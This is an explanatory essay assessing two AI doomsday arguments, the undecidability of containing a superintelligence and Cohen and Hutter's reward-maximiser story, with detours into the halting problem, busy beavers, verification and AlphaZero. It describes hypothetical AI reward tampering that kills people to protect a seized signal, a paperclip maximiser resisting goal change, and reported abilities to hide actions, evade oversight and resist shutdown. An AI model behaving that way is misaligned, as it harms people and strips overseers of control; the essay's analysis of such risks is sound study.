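# Two AI doomsday stories, the uncontainable superintelligence and the reward-maximising machine, and how plausible each is

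## The two stories and the terms they need

For more than two decades, philosophers and computer scientists have debated whether an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end human life. Two arguments from that debate, both published in scientific journals, describe how it might happen. Each concerns a kind of machine that does not yet exist.

In the superintelligence story, someone builds a program that outthinks the best human minds in practically every field, feeds it information about the state of the world and gives it a large, benevolent task. The task might be to maximise happiness, an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The program might compute that the most efficient method is to destroy all life on Earth and run fast simulations of happy thoughts. Its operators would like a safeguard that examines the program beforehand, blocks it if it is going to harm people and otherwise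 lets it run. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argued that nobody can write a safeguard that gets this right for every program. The proof builds on Alan Turing's work in the 1930s on the limits of computing. The final version of the paper appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in January 2021.

In the reward story, designers give a machine a sensible measure of success. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne made the argument in *AI Magazine* in 2022, and Cohen and Hutter retold it for general readers in The Conversation. Imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera points at the display, and a program picks whichever actions will make the number high. A capable enough program would work out that it receives the number through the camera, so a slip of paper reading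 "1" in front of the lens would score as well as a better world. After that, the machine could lose its perfect score only if something disturbed the camera, such as an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a person. It could always use more energy to protect the camera a little better, so it would keep taking energy until people had none left to live on. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes a variant in which the machine glues a photograph of a smiling face to its camera and then eliminates anyone who might remove it.

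Neither argument depends on the other. The pairing comes from Mind Matters' *Two Computer Doomsday Scenarios*, a short article from November 2022 whose writer doubted both. The writer objected that we have no reason to believe we can build a computer far beyond human comprehension, though we can build one whose results are hard to explain. The writer also argued that a computer would turn its powers on us only if programmers gave it the aim of total control, which they could presumably remove. Finally, the writer thought the human race was not likely to unite to build such a machine, just as it did not finish the Tower of Babel. The article quotes the containment argument from a summary by the science journalist David Nield, which bases it mainly on the machine's incomprehensibility. That helps explain why the article attacks comprehension first, although the proof itself depends on what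 one program can compute about another.

Mind Matters is an outlet of the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, part of the non-profit Discovery Institute. The Center's *About the Center* gives its mission as exploring AI "in light of the enduring truth of human exceptionalism", the view that human beings differ from everything else in kind, not just in degree. Its *What's at Stake in the Debate over AI* (2018) lists creativity, understanding, natural language and consciousness as capacities that computers, on current indications, will never have. The claim about natural language has held up worst, since commercial programs now write fluent prose, though the Center can reply, with the philosopher John Searle, that producing sentences is different from understanding them. The briefing also cites Turing as proof that machines have limits, while Alfonseca and colleagues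 use the same result to show that people's control over machines is limited. The Center had already decided whether machines could ever surpass people before anyone there wrote about these two arguments, although that does not make its objections wrong.

### Superintelligence, agents and rewards

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Alfonseca and colleagues use the same definition. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, does not meet it because it could only play chess, and even at chess it was not vastly better than the best people. The scientific community achieves what no single person could, but it does not qualify either because it is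 not one integrated intellect. As Bostrom remarks, nobody can hold a conversation with "the scientific community". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a weaker notion, covering systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual tasks but are not necessarily far better than the best people.

The terms of the reward story are easier to learn from a small example, a program that plays an old arcade game. In the game, a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and each broken brick adds ten points. Many times a second, the program receives a picture of the screen and sends back a command to move the paddle left, move it right or keep it still. Nobody has given the program rules for playing well, and at first its commands are close to random. Whenever a series of commands leads to more points, a training procedure adjusts the program to make similar commands more likely in similar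 positions. After a great many games, the program plays well.

A program of this sort, which observes its surroundings and chooses actions to bring about some outcome, is called an agent. The training procedure is called reinforcement learning, and the points are the reward, a number that stands for what the designers want. If the rewards at successive moments are r₁, r₂, r₃, …, the agent's task is to choose actions that maximise the expected value of r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …, which is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Because the whole sum counts, a good player will give up points now to gain more later. "Choose" and "goal" are shorthand for a calculation and don't imply feelings or malice.

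The agent does not know at the start how its actions affect the reward, so it has to experiment. Cohen and Hutter trace this problem to the pathologist William Thompson, who asked in 1933 how a doctor should assign two untested treatments to successive patients to cure as many as possible. A doctor who always gives the treatment that looks better so far may never find out that the other one works. In the reward story, the trouble begins when the agent experiments with a slip of paper.

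Designers use reward to shape a program during training. The finished program may then calculate how to get more reward, or it may merely have habits that earned reward in training. For the reward story to work, the program would have to calculate how to get more reward.

### A bad goal and a seized signal

In the arcade game, what the designers want (skilful play), what the score counts (broken bricks) and the number that reaches the program usually go together. But the score can rise without skilful play, and the number that reaches the program can differ from the score.

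Suppose the program finds a glitch that makes one brick break over and over. The score still counts broken bricks correctly, but broken bricks no longer indicate skill. This is a badly chosen goal, and the best-known story about one is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser. In his 2003 paper, a well-meaning team designs a superintelligence and mistakenly gives it the top goal of making paperclips. It turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. Journalists still use the example, as Gulf News did in September 2026 in *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*.

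Suppose instead that the program finds a way to write any number into the memory where the computer keeps the score. It would then no longer need bricks to raise its score. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealised learning agents, includes a simple version of this case. The agent moves around a grid collecting rewards, but one tile lets it alter its own sensors so that every later reward reads as roughly 10¹⁶, the largest whole number the programming language handles safely. This is far more than the agent could earn by following the rules. The demonstration shows the incentive clearly, but it is weak evidence about real systems because the programmers put the tile there.

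Researchers use "reward hacking" for any route to a high score that the designers did not intend, including both the glitch and the overwritten score. "Reward tampering", or "wireheading", means the narrower case of interfering with the process that produces or delivers the reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) reports that learning agents had already won video games by exploiting bugs. Its example of tampering, a board-game program that interferes with the sensor counting its score, was something that could happen "in principle". *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues for taking tampering seriously because people can see at once how it would raise the reward, and the paper finds no principled reason why a future system designed to maximise reward could not see this too.

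The distinction affects which remedies would work. A paperclip maximiser would have no use for a rigged paperclip counter, since a false reading adds no paperclips to the world. Bostrom argues that it would even resist any change to its goal, because a machine that stopped caring about paperclips would make fewer of them. Its designers chose the wrong goal, and a better one would have saved them. But a better goal does not help against a machine that seizes its reward signal, because the machine bypasses whatever the signal was measuring. In Cohen and Hutter's example, people die even though the box reports the goodness of the world perfectly. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) concludes that the remedy for tampering is to build agents that do not control their own reward signal and cannot come to control it.

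### The chain of links

For either story to come true, five things have to happen.

1. People become able to build the machine.
2. Someone builds it.
3. The machine acts against people.
4. Nobody stops it.
5. It wins, and people die or lose what they need to live.

A story can be no more plausible than its weakest necessary link. Suppose a reader gives four of the five links a probability of 90 per cent each and the other 5 per cent, in each case assuming that the earlier links hold. The whole chain then has a probability of about 3 per cent, and even certainty about the four stronger links would raise it only to 5 per cent. An objection breaks a link only if it rules out something the link needs. For example, the objection that humanity will not unite to build a superintelligence does not break the second link if one company or government can build one alone.

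The researchers who made the two arguments do not claim to have established every link. Alfonseca told Yuan (2021), a reporter for the technology site Synced, that people might never reach even AGI, in which case the theorem would be "just a theoretical exercise". On the second link, Bostrom said more bluntly that if superintelligence is feasible, someone will probably develop it sooner or later. Cohen and Hutter were more hopeful because they thought so few groups were pursuing advanced reinforcement learning that someone could talk them out of it.

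The two stories differ most at the third link. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that no general procedure can determine in advance whether a superintelligence will harm people, and they add that its objectives may be incomprehensible to us, but they offer no argument that it would do harm. Cohen and Hutter do supply a motive, and nobody has to program it in. In their story, programmers write an instruction to maximise reward, and control over people follows as a means, if the argument's several assumptions hold. This weakens the suggestion in Mind Matters that programmers could simply remove the aim of total control, since they never wrote that aim.

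For the last two links, Alfonseca and colleagues now have the stronger case. They prove that no containment safeguard works for every program, though one might still work for the particular program we need to contain. Cohen and Hutter only assume, as they openly state, that an agent could gain so much power and that sufficiently advanced agents would beat people in a direct contest.

### How far existing machines have come

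No existing system is a superintelligence. In September, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* summarised the International AI Safety Report 2026 as finding that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios also pointed to recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own, so these abilities already exist to some degree.

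The most widely cited measure of progress comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. Its "time horizon" is the length of software task that a system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Until recently the horizon of the leading systems doubled about every four months. METR updated the evidence on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*, some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the systems did worse on work that called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The horizon also measures progress unevenly. *On the estimation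 and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 systems and found the step from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase.

AI systems have also begun to speed up AI development. METR spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range of uncertainty as 1.3 to 3 times, and its rough guess that AI accounts for four fifths of the acceleration. Anthropic's researchers still used the models mainly as assistants. The company removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders must take the estimate largely on trust.

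People disagree about what these figures imply for when a superintelligence might arrive. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported in November that some experts thought one might arrive as soon as 2027. The same month, Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He found that the systems completed far shorter real research tasks than the forecasts implied, and that the gap at OpenAI had widened between June and October.

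## The proof that a superintelligence cannot be contained

Alfonseca and colleagues prove in about half a page that no safeguard can screen every program correctly. But the proof depends on two of Turing's ideas, the Turing machine and the halting problem, and on a style of argument called reduction.

### Turing machines and the halting problem

In 1936 Turing described an imaginary computer so simple that mathematicians could prove things about it. It has an endless tape of squares, each of which is blank or holds a symbol. The machine looks at one square at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of internal states. For each state and symbol, a table of rules gives what to write in the square, which way to move and which state to enter next. Here is a complete machine with two states, A and B. It starts in state A on a blank tape.

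| State | If the square is blank | If the square holds a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to B |
| B | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, move right, stop |

Anyone can run this machine with a pencil. It writes a 1 and moves right, writes another 1 and moves left, and stops after six steps with four 1s in a row.

Turing showed that a universal machine can read a description of any other machine from its tape and imitate it, much as a laptop runs whatever program its owner installs. According to the Church–Turing thesis, some Turing machine can compute anything that a step-by-step procedure can. The thesis is an assumption, but nobody has found an exception. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that it would limit a superintelligence too, because that would still be a physical device. Known physics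 offers no way to compute what Turing machines cannot. A quantum computer may finish some calculations far sooner, but it cannot compute anything that a Turing machine cannot.

Some machines never stop. If the rule for state A on a blank square is to leave it blank, move right and stay in A, the machine moves along the tape forever, as the rule makes obvious. Other cases are much harder. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program can test the even numbers one after another and stop at the first exception. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Turing machine needs only 25 states to do this. Nobody knows whether that machine stops, because nobody knows whether the conjecture is true. Watching it run won't settle the matter, since a machine that has run for a billion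 steps may stop at the next one.

Solving the halting problem would require a single procedure that correctly determines, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Turing proved that no such procedure exists. Suppose a programmer claims to have written one, called Halts. Someone else can then write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of a program and uses Halts to check whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. Contrary then loops forever if the answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". When Contrary is given its own text, Halts is therefore wrong about Contrary whichever answer it gives.

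Computer scientists call the halting problem undecidable because, as Turing proved, no single procedure can correctly tell, for every program and input, whether the program will halt. The term applies only to infinite sets of questions. A question about one program and one input has a correct answer, and one of two trivial procedures, "always answer yes" or "always answer no", gives it, even if we don't know which.

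Once mathematicians know that one problem is undecidable, they can use reduction to prove that others are undecidable too. They show that anyone who could solve the new problem could use the solution to solve the halting problem. Since the halting problem is undecidable, the new problem must be as well.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that someone can state precisely, in a programming language, what counts as harming people, which gives the designers of the safeguard a great advantage. They divide containment into two functions. Harm(R, D) takes a program R and its input D, which for a superintelligence would be the state of the world. It returns TRUE if running R on D would harm people and FALSE otherwise. Control(R, D) uses Harm, disables the program if the result is TRUE and lets it run if the result is FALSE.

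The proof then needs one specially built program, HaltHarm(T, I), where T is any Turing machine and I is any input to it. The program has two instructions:

1. Run T on I.
2. Run HarmHumans(), an operation that harms people and finishes in a finite time.

A Turing machine has no contact with the outside world, so the first instruction hurts nobody. The program reaches the second instruction only if T stops, so HaltHarm harms people exactly when T stops on I. If Harm gave the right answer for every program, its answer for HaltHarm would show whether T stops. Since T and I can be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem. No program can do that, so Harm cannot exist. A perfect Control function cannot exist either, because an operator could tell whether T stops by checking whether Control blocked HaltHarm.

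Suppose T is the machine that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture. HaltHarm then hurts people only if some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes. A perfect harm checker would have to settle the conjecture before it could declare the program safe, and it would have to settle every other open question that someone could encode this way.

To apply this result about programs in general to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues add Assumption 2. They assume that a superintelligence can simulate a universal Turing machine, that its inputs include everything a universal machine could run, and that its programming language contains at least one operation like HarmHumans(). They conclude that the containment problem is incomputable, meaning that no single algorithm solves every instance of it.

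The proof assumes that a superintelligence can simulate any Turing machine, but this ability alone does not make a particular machine unpredictable. If the machine will run any program people give it, and those programs can trigger the harmful operation, then no procedure can predict for every possible input whether it will do harm. But the machine might run other people's programs only in an isolated part of its memory, from which no instruction reaches the outside world. It would still meet the assumption, and the proof would give no reason to think its behaviour unpredictable.

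### Where the press account goes wrong

The proof does not rely on either claim in the summary that Mind Matters quoted, that people could control a superintelligence only by simulating it and that they could not simulate what they do not comprehend. HaltHarm is two lines long and easy to understand, but nobody can predict in every case whether it will cause harm, because nobody can predict in every case whether the program T that it runs will halt. A superintelligence that screened other programs would face the same limit, since Turing's result applies to every computing machine, however capable. The proof does not address whether people could follow the reasoning of a stronger machine.

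The contradiction arises whether or not the checker simulates the program. The proof is easy to misread on this point because, just before it, Alfonseca and colleagues assert that any solution to the harming problem must simulate the program.

Mind Matters also told its readers that nobody can logically know whether a computer program will stop, but anyone can know this about the two-state machine above after six steps. The journal version of the paper adds a sentence explaining that Turing's result does not make every program unpredictable. Its abstract says only that "total containment" is impossible in principle, whereas the preprint said this of "such containment". Mind Matters also compared the machine to a HAL 9000 that nobody could turn off, but the theorem concerns predictions made before a program runs and does not address off switches.

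### Busy beavers

To show how hard containment would be in practice, Alfonseca and colleagues use a game that the mathematician Tibor Radó invented in 1962. In the game, every Turing machine with a given number of states and two symbols starts on a blank tape. Of the machines that eventually stop, the one that leaves the most 1s on the tape is the busy beaver. A related number, S(n), is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine takes before stopping. S(2) is 6, so the machine in the table runs as long as a two-state machine can run and still stop. S(3) is 21 and S(4) is 107.

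No program can compute S(n) for every n, because such a program would let us solve the halting problem for machines that start on a blank tape. To find out whether an n-state machine ever stops, we would run it for S(n) steps. If it was still running, we would know that it never stops.

When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote their paper, nobody knew S(5). In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps and leaves 4,098 ones, but another machine might run longer before stopping. Drawing on a 2003 list by Georgi Georgiev, who writes as Skelet, the paper reported about 40 five-state machines that researchers believed would run forever but had not proved would do so. The computer scientist Allen Brady had predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state value.

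In the spring of 2024 a contributor known only as mxdys released a proof that S(5) is 47,176,870. The proof is written in Coq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. According to Blanchard and colleagues, an online collaboration, made up mostly of people without academic posts, spent two years on the work leading up to it. There are about 16.7 trillion possible five-state machines, but many differ only in the names of their states or in rules that the machine never reaches. The proof sets these duplicates aside and determines whether each of the remaining 181,385,789 machines stops.

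Running a machine is enough to show that it stops, but to show that one never stops, the collaborators usually looked for a set of situations it could not leave. Each situation consists of a state, a position and the contents of the tape. The set had to include the starting situation, contain no situation in which the machine stops, and have no rule that led out of it. For the drifting machine above, the set is every situation in which the machine is in state A and the tape is blank. The collaborators wrote programs, called deciders, to find such sets automatically. Turing's theorem implies that no decider handles every machine, so they wrote several, each suited to a large family of machines. The deciders all failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of the thirteen falls into a repeating loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, and the proof for another takes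 almost 7,000 lines. All thirteen came from Georgiev's list of 43 or from the machines he said he had settled by hand. Since the full proof covers every five-state machine, nothing on his list remains open.

The busy-beaver question is undecidable in general, but the five-state case now has a complete answer. These facts are compatible, as Alfonseca and colleagues recognised in the journal version of their paper. Undecidability does not rule out finding the answer for a given n, but it means that the methods must grow more complex without limit as n rises.

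The six-state case shows how quickly the difficulty grows. There are about 33 billion machines to consider, and about 1,214 were still unsettled when Blanchard and colleagues wrote. One of them, Antihydra, is equivalent to a puzzle about a sequence of whole numbers that starts at 8. Each number is multiplied by one and a half and rounded down to get the next, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. The machine stops only if the count of odd numbers ever exceeds twice the count of even ones. The estimated chance of this is less than one in 10 to the power of 224 million, but nobody has proved that it never happens. With many more states, a proof can be impossible in principle. Logicians have built a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory. If the axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but nobody can prove this from the axioms.

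Alfonseca and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that inspecting a superintelligence would be harder than inspecting a busy beaver. This seems right for a program chosen without regard to whether anyone can analyse it. Hundreds of people took two years to analyse machines whose rules fit in a table with ten entries. But they had to analyse every such machine, including the hardest ones, whereas developers who want a safe AI need to find only one program that they can analyse and that does the job.

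### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies to ordinary software as much as to a superintelligence, because the proof doesn't depend on intelligence. If HarmHumans() is replaced with an instruction to delete a file, the same argument proves that no procedure can predict, for every program, whether it will delete the file. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events ending in a missile launch, and that people sensibly use their phones anyway. They doubt that this practical confidence would extend to a superintelligence. They may be right, but the reason would have to be the machine's abilities or goals, since the theorem covers phones too.

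The theorem also requires the safeguard to block every harmful program and no others. A checker that blocks everything would never let a harmful program through, but it would be useless. A better checker would pass only programs that come with a proof of safety and block the rest, including some harmless ones. No theorem rules out such a checker. Alfonseca and colleagues say that at best we would have to accept a small but nonzero error rate, but this applies only to a checker that must give a verdict on every program. A low average error rate would also be little comfort, because the superintelligence would not be a random draw from all possible programs.

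A guard program can even stop HaltHarm without predicting anything, including whether T will halt. It lets T run for any length of time and cuts the power if the next instruction is HarmHumans(). This is easy only because the harmful instruction has a label. In the real world, an email or an order for chemicals may be harmless or deadly depending on what happens afterwards, and the guard would have to judge which. The proof assumes a precise definition of harm, so it leaves out what may be the hardest part of the practical problem.

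Developers also choose what they run. Fox quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote in 2019 that if someone handed us a highly intelligent machine and told us to work out how to control it, "we would be toast". Russell said that fortunately we design the machine ourselves, but he added that the same pessimism applies to methods that guarantee we won't understand the result. Today's developers mostly train AI systems, adjusting a vast collection of numbers until the outputs are good, rather than writing their behaviour line by line. The result may be closer to a busy beaver than to a program written with a proof in mind. Developers could choose a provable program instead, but they would have to give up much of their present method.

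Real computers, unlike Turing machines, have finite memory. A computer with M bits can be in only 2ᴹ different conditions, so if it runs for more steps than that without outside input, it must have returned to an earlier condition and will repeat the same steps forever. In principle, therefore, anyone can determine whether it stops. This is of little practical use, because even for a million bits, about an eighth of a megabyte, the number of conditions has more than 300,000 digits. Melo, Máximo and colleagues add in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) that checking one computer this way takes a much bigger computer, whose own behaviour then needs checking.

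A time limit helps more. Suppose the first instruction of HaltHarm becomes "run T on I for at most a million steps, and quit if it has not finished". A checker can then run T on I in isolation for a million steps and see whether it stops. This removes the contradiction, although the checker may take as long as the program it checks. A program with a time limit may still do harm within that limit.

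### Whether provable programs would be too weak

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this. Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets a specification, already works for some safety-critical software, and they give train scheduling as an example. But they say it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs. Developers would write a superintelligence in a Turing-complete language, meaning one that can express any program a Turing machine can run, and would give it powerful sensors and the state of the world as input. Without these, Alfonseca and colleagues say, it could not help with epidemics, poverty or climate change.

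The point about the language is weak, because a program can be predictable even if its language also allows unpredictable ones. Restricted languages can also handle hard problems. Coq accepts only programs that are guaranteed to finish, and mxdys used it to settle a question that researchers had worked on since the 1980s.

Melo and colleagues make a similar point about neural networks. A standard network performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as addition and multiplication, for each output, so it always finishes. A chatbot produces text by running such a network repeatedly, and its developers set a maximum length in case it never produces the signal to stop. Developers make an agent by putting the chatbot in an open-ended loop, which may never end. A counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of rounds guarantees that it stops.

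Their larger proposal is to build AI systems from parts that provably have the desired property, joined in ways that preserve it. In one small example, an image classifier should report its confidence that a picture shows a cat as a number between 0 and 1, but nothing in its training prevents it from reporting 1.3. If its designers add a final step that forces every number into that range, the property holds for every possible picture, and nobody has to inspect the network. More generally, a "judge" program could examine each output and replace any it rejects with a harmless default.

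The final version of the paper appeared in *Scientific Reports* as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025), a title that is easy to misread. Melo and colleagues say that always halting does not make a machine aligned. It only means that a computer could check whether the machine is aligned, and checking every possible input of L bits takes 2ᴸ runs. They also assume that someone can supply the judge. Alfonseca and colleagues' reply is stronger on this point, because the state of the world is a much harder input than a railway timetable. An engineer can specify that two trains must never occupy the same stretch of track, but nobody has written a comparable specification for "harms no one".

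Fox also challenges the part of the argument that uses a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. Rice proved that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has the property. Alfonseca and colleagues infer that we might not even know when superintelligent machines had arrived. Fox objects that the theorem does not cover properties that depend on how a program does its work. Having exactly five states is one of these, and we can check it by counting them. Fox suspects that intelligence is another, since a ChatGPT that took a year to answer each question would hardly seem intelligent.

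Fox offers this as a conjecture, and a property that falls outside Rice's theorem may still be undecidable for other reasons. Fox prefers a stricter definition of containment, under which a machine must also leak no dangerous information while it computes, for example by writing a secret on its tape and then erasing it. Fox argues that it is still unknown whether this kind of containment is decidable, but accepts that containment as Alfonseca and colleagues define it is undecidable. The objection therefore weakens their claim about recognising a superintelligence but does not affect their main theorem. A simpler answer to the worry about recognition is that people can test the particular machine in front of them.

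In the newest contribution, a preprint titled *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) agrees with Melo and colleagues that a verifier can in principle check one fixed system that is finite and always halts. But an AI that rewrites its own code becomes a new program each time. Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's theorem to the rewriting process and concludes that no algorithm can determine, for every such system, whether a safe version will produce another safe version. He argues that a second AI could not solve this by supervising the first, because any supervisor capable enough would also need checking. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can remain certified as safe.

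That conclusion goes too far if it is meant to cover every design. A chess program could retrain itself every night but send each move through a fixed final stage, which it cannot alter and which lets only legal moves through. However much its play changed, the proof that it makes only legal moves would remain valid. Gumbau Mezquita counts such shields as a sacrifice of generality, and the program does lose the ability to rewrite its final stage. The theorem covers every possible way of rewriting, but designers can permit only the ways that leave the shield alone. In chess, this restriction rules out nothing that anyone wants. For a machine at work in the world, what is lost would depend on whether anyone could define the forbidden outputs as clearly as the rules of chess define an illegal move.

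Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues more broadly that the problem of controlling AI has no solution, and that the best we can hope for is "Safer AI", never completely safe AI. He does not think partial safety is enough when human extinction is possible. He confines his analysis to what he considers the likely worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and he grants that people can fully verify a program that plays tic-tac-toe. He also puts the burden of proof on those who think AI can be controlled. He says computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it, and he knows of no rigorous argument that the control problem is solvable.

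It is fair to ask for such an argument, but its absence does not prove that control is impossible. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who pointed out that a claim of impossibility covers every mind anyone could design, so a single counterexample would refute it. Theorems like the one Alfonseca and colleagues proved do not support so broad a claim. They rule out a method that works for all programs, but some capable program might still be controllable. No phone or aircraft meets Yampolskiy's standard of complete safety. A superintelligence may deserve a stricter standard than a phone does, since people might not survive the first failure, but the lack of a proof that a machine is safe does not show how likely it is to do harm.

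## Whether people can follow a machine that outthinks them

The containment theorem holds whether or not people can understand the machine. But the superintelligence story depends on people failing to understand it in some way, because operators who could see what the machine was about to do would have a chance to stop it. Mind Matters doubted that anyone can build a machine "far beyond human comprehension". People use such phrases for at least four different problems, however, and the story does not depend on the most extreme of them.

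### What "beyond comprehension" can mean

A club player watching a top chess program cannot predict its every move, since anyone who could would play as well as the program. Any machine that is better than people at something will therefore be somewhat unpredictable to them. But the club player can still be almost certain that the program will win and that all its moves will be legal.

Many of the program's surprising moves make sense to a player as soon as someone points out the threat. For others, the only explanation may be that the program examined a vast number of continuations and rated this one slightly higher than the rest.

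Checking a move is different from explaining it. A player who could never have found a forced checkmate in three moves can still confirm it by trying every reply. A quiet move that slightly improves the position can't be checked this way, so the player has to trust the program or wait to see how the game goes.

The most extreme possibility is that a machine has an idea no person could grasp, however good the teaching. Evidence of such an idea would be hard to identify, because someone who failed to understand it might only have needed a longer lesson.

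The superintelligence story depends on people failing to check the machine's plans. If operators can tell whether a plan would hurt anyone, it doesn't matter that they could not have predicted it or thought of it themselves. Checking can fail even when people could eventually learn the ideas involved. If biologists would need two years to understand a plan that the machine will carry out in days, they cannot check it in time. Explanations matter mainly because they help people check, and they help only if they describe what the machine is really doing. Mind Matters therefore sets a higher bar than the story requires, because a machine whose results are merely hard to understand could be enough, provided it is also powerful.

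### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) examines whether AlphaZero had learned things that people don't know, and whether people could learn them.

AlphaZero has two parts. A neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers and uses them to suggest moves and estimate who is winning. A search then explores possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers took the continuation that AlphaZero preferred and compared it with others that the search had rejected. They looked for a set of weights, v, that gave the preferred continuation a higher score at every step:

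v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's numbers at the same step of the preferred and rejected continuations, and the dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. Many sets of weights satisfy this condition, so the researchers chose the set with the smallest total size, which leaves out most irrelevant numbers. They took v to represent a concept, meaning whatever feature of the position led AlphaZero to choose that plan. Before looking for new concepts, they tested the method on strategic themes people had already labelled, and the weights gave the right ordering in about 92 per cent of unseen cases.

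Most of the candidate concepts were useless for teaching, because people already knew them or they applied to only one position. The researchers therefore trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept and kept only the concepts that helped it with positions it had not seen, which removed 97.6 per cent of them. They then dropped 27.1 per cent of the remainder because those concepts fitted patterns in human games too well to count as new.

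Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, among the best players in the world. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues report the scores as percentages, and multiplying these by the number of puzzles in each round gives the number of correct answers.

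| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's solutions | After, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop to provoke a pawn move and then retreated. The grandmaster had moved the bishop directly to the retreat square, which looks like a faster way to do the same thing. But the provoked pawn move left a weakness near Black's king, and in one continuation this allowed White to give up the queen for two lesser pieces and come out ahead. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the bishop move clever. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on that concept in the first round and two of four in the last. The teaching failed for another concept, which involved giving up material for space. The grandmaster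 found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but missed its move in another afterwards.

The numbers are small, and the fourth grandmaster's improvement amounts to a single puzzle. No comparison group practised without AlphaZero's solutions, so familiarity with the format or easier puzzles in the last round could account for part of the gain. But the grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one, so the scores may understate what they learned. The selection of concepts matters more, because the researchers taught only ideas that a weaker program had already learned, and they taught them to four of the people most likely to understand them.

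Even so, the study counts against the assumption that people cannot learn what a superhuman machine knows. It gives less reason to think they could check its decisions. After their lesson, the grandmasters still disagreed with AlphaZero on 28 of the 52 new puzzles. If their job had been to approve its moves, they would have had to reject many good ones or accept moves they did not understand. Conditions were also favourable, since the researchers could inspect the whole network, and chess has fixed rules and a clear winner.

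### Proofs that people can check but could not have found

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Multiplying 89 by 97 to get 8,633 takes a moment, but someone given only 8,633 has to search for the factors. Similarly, a reader can confirm that each step of a mathematical proof follows from earlier ones without being able to come up with any of them. Lean, a programming language for proofs, lets a computer check the steps, as Coq did for the busy-beaver proof. A mathematician who relies on a Lean proof has to trust the checking program, but not the person or machine that wrote the proof.

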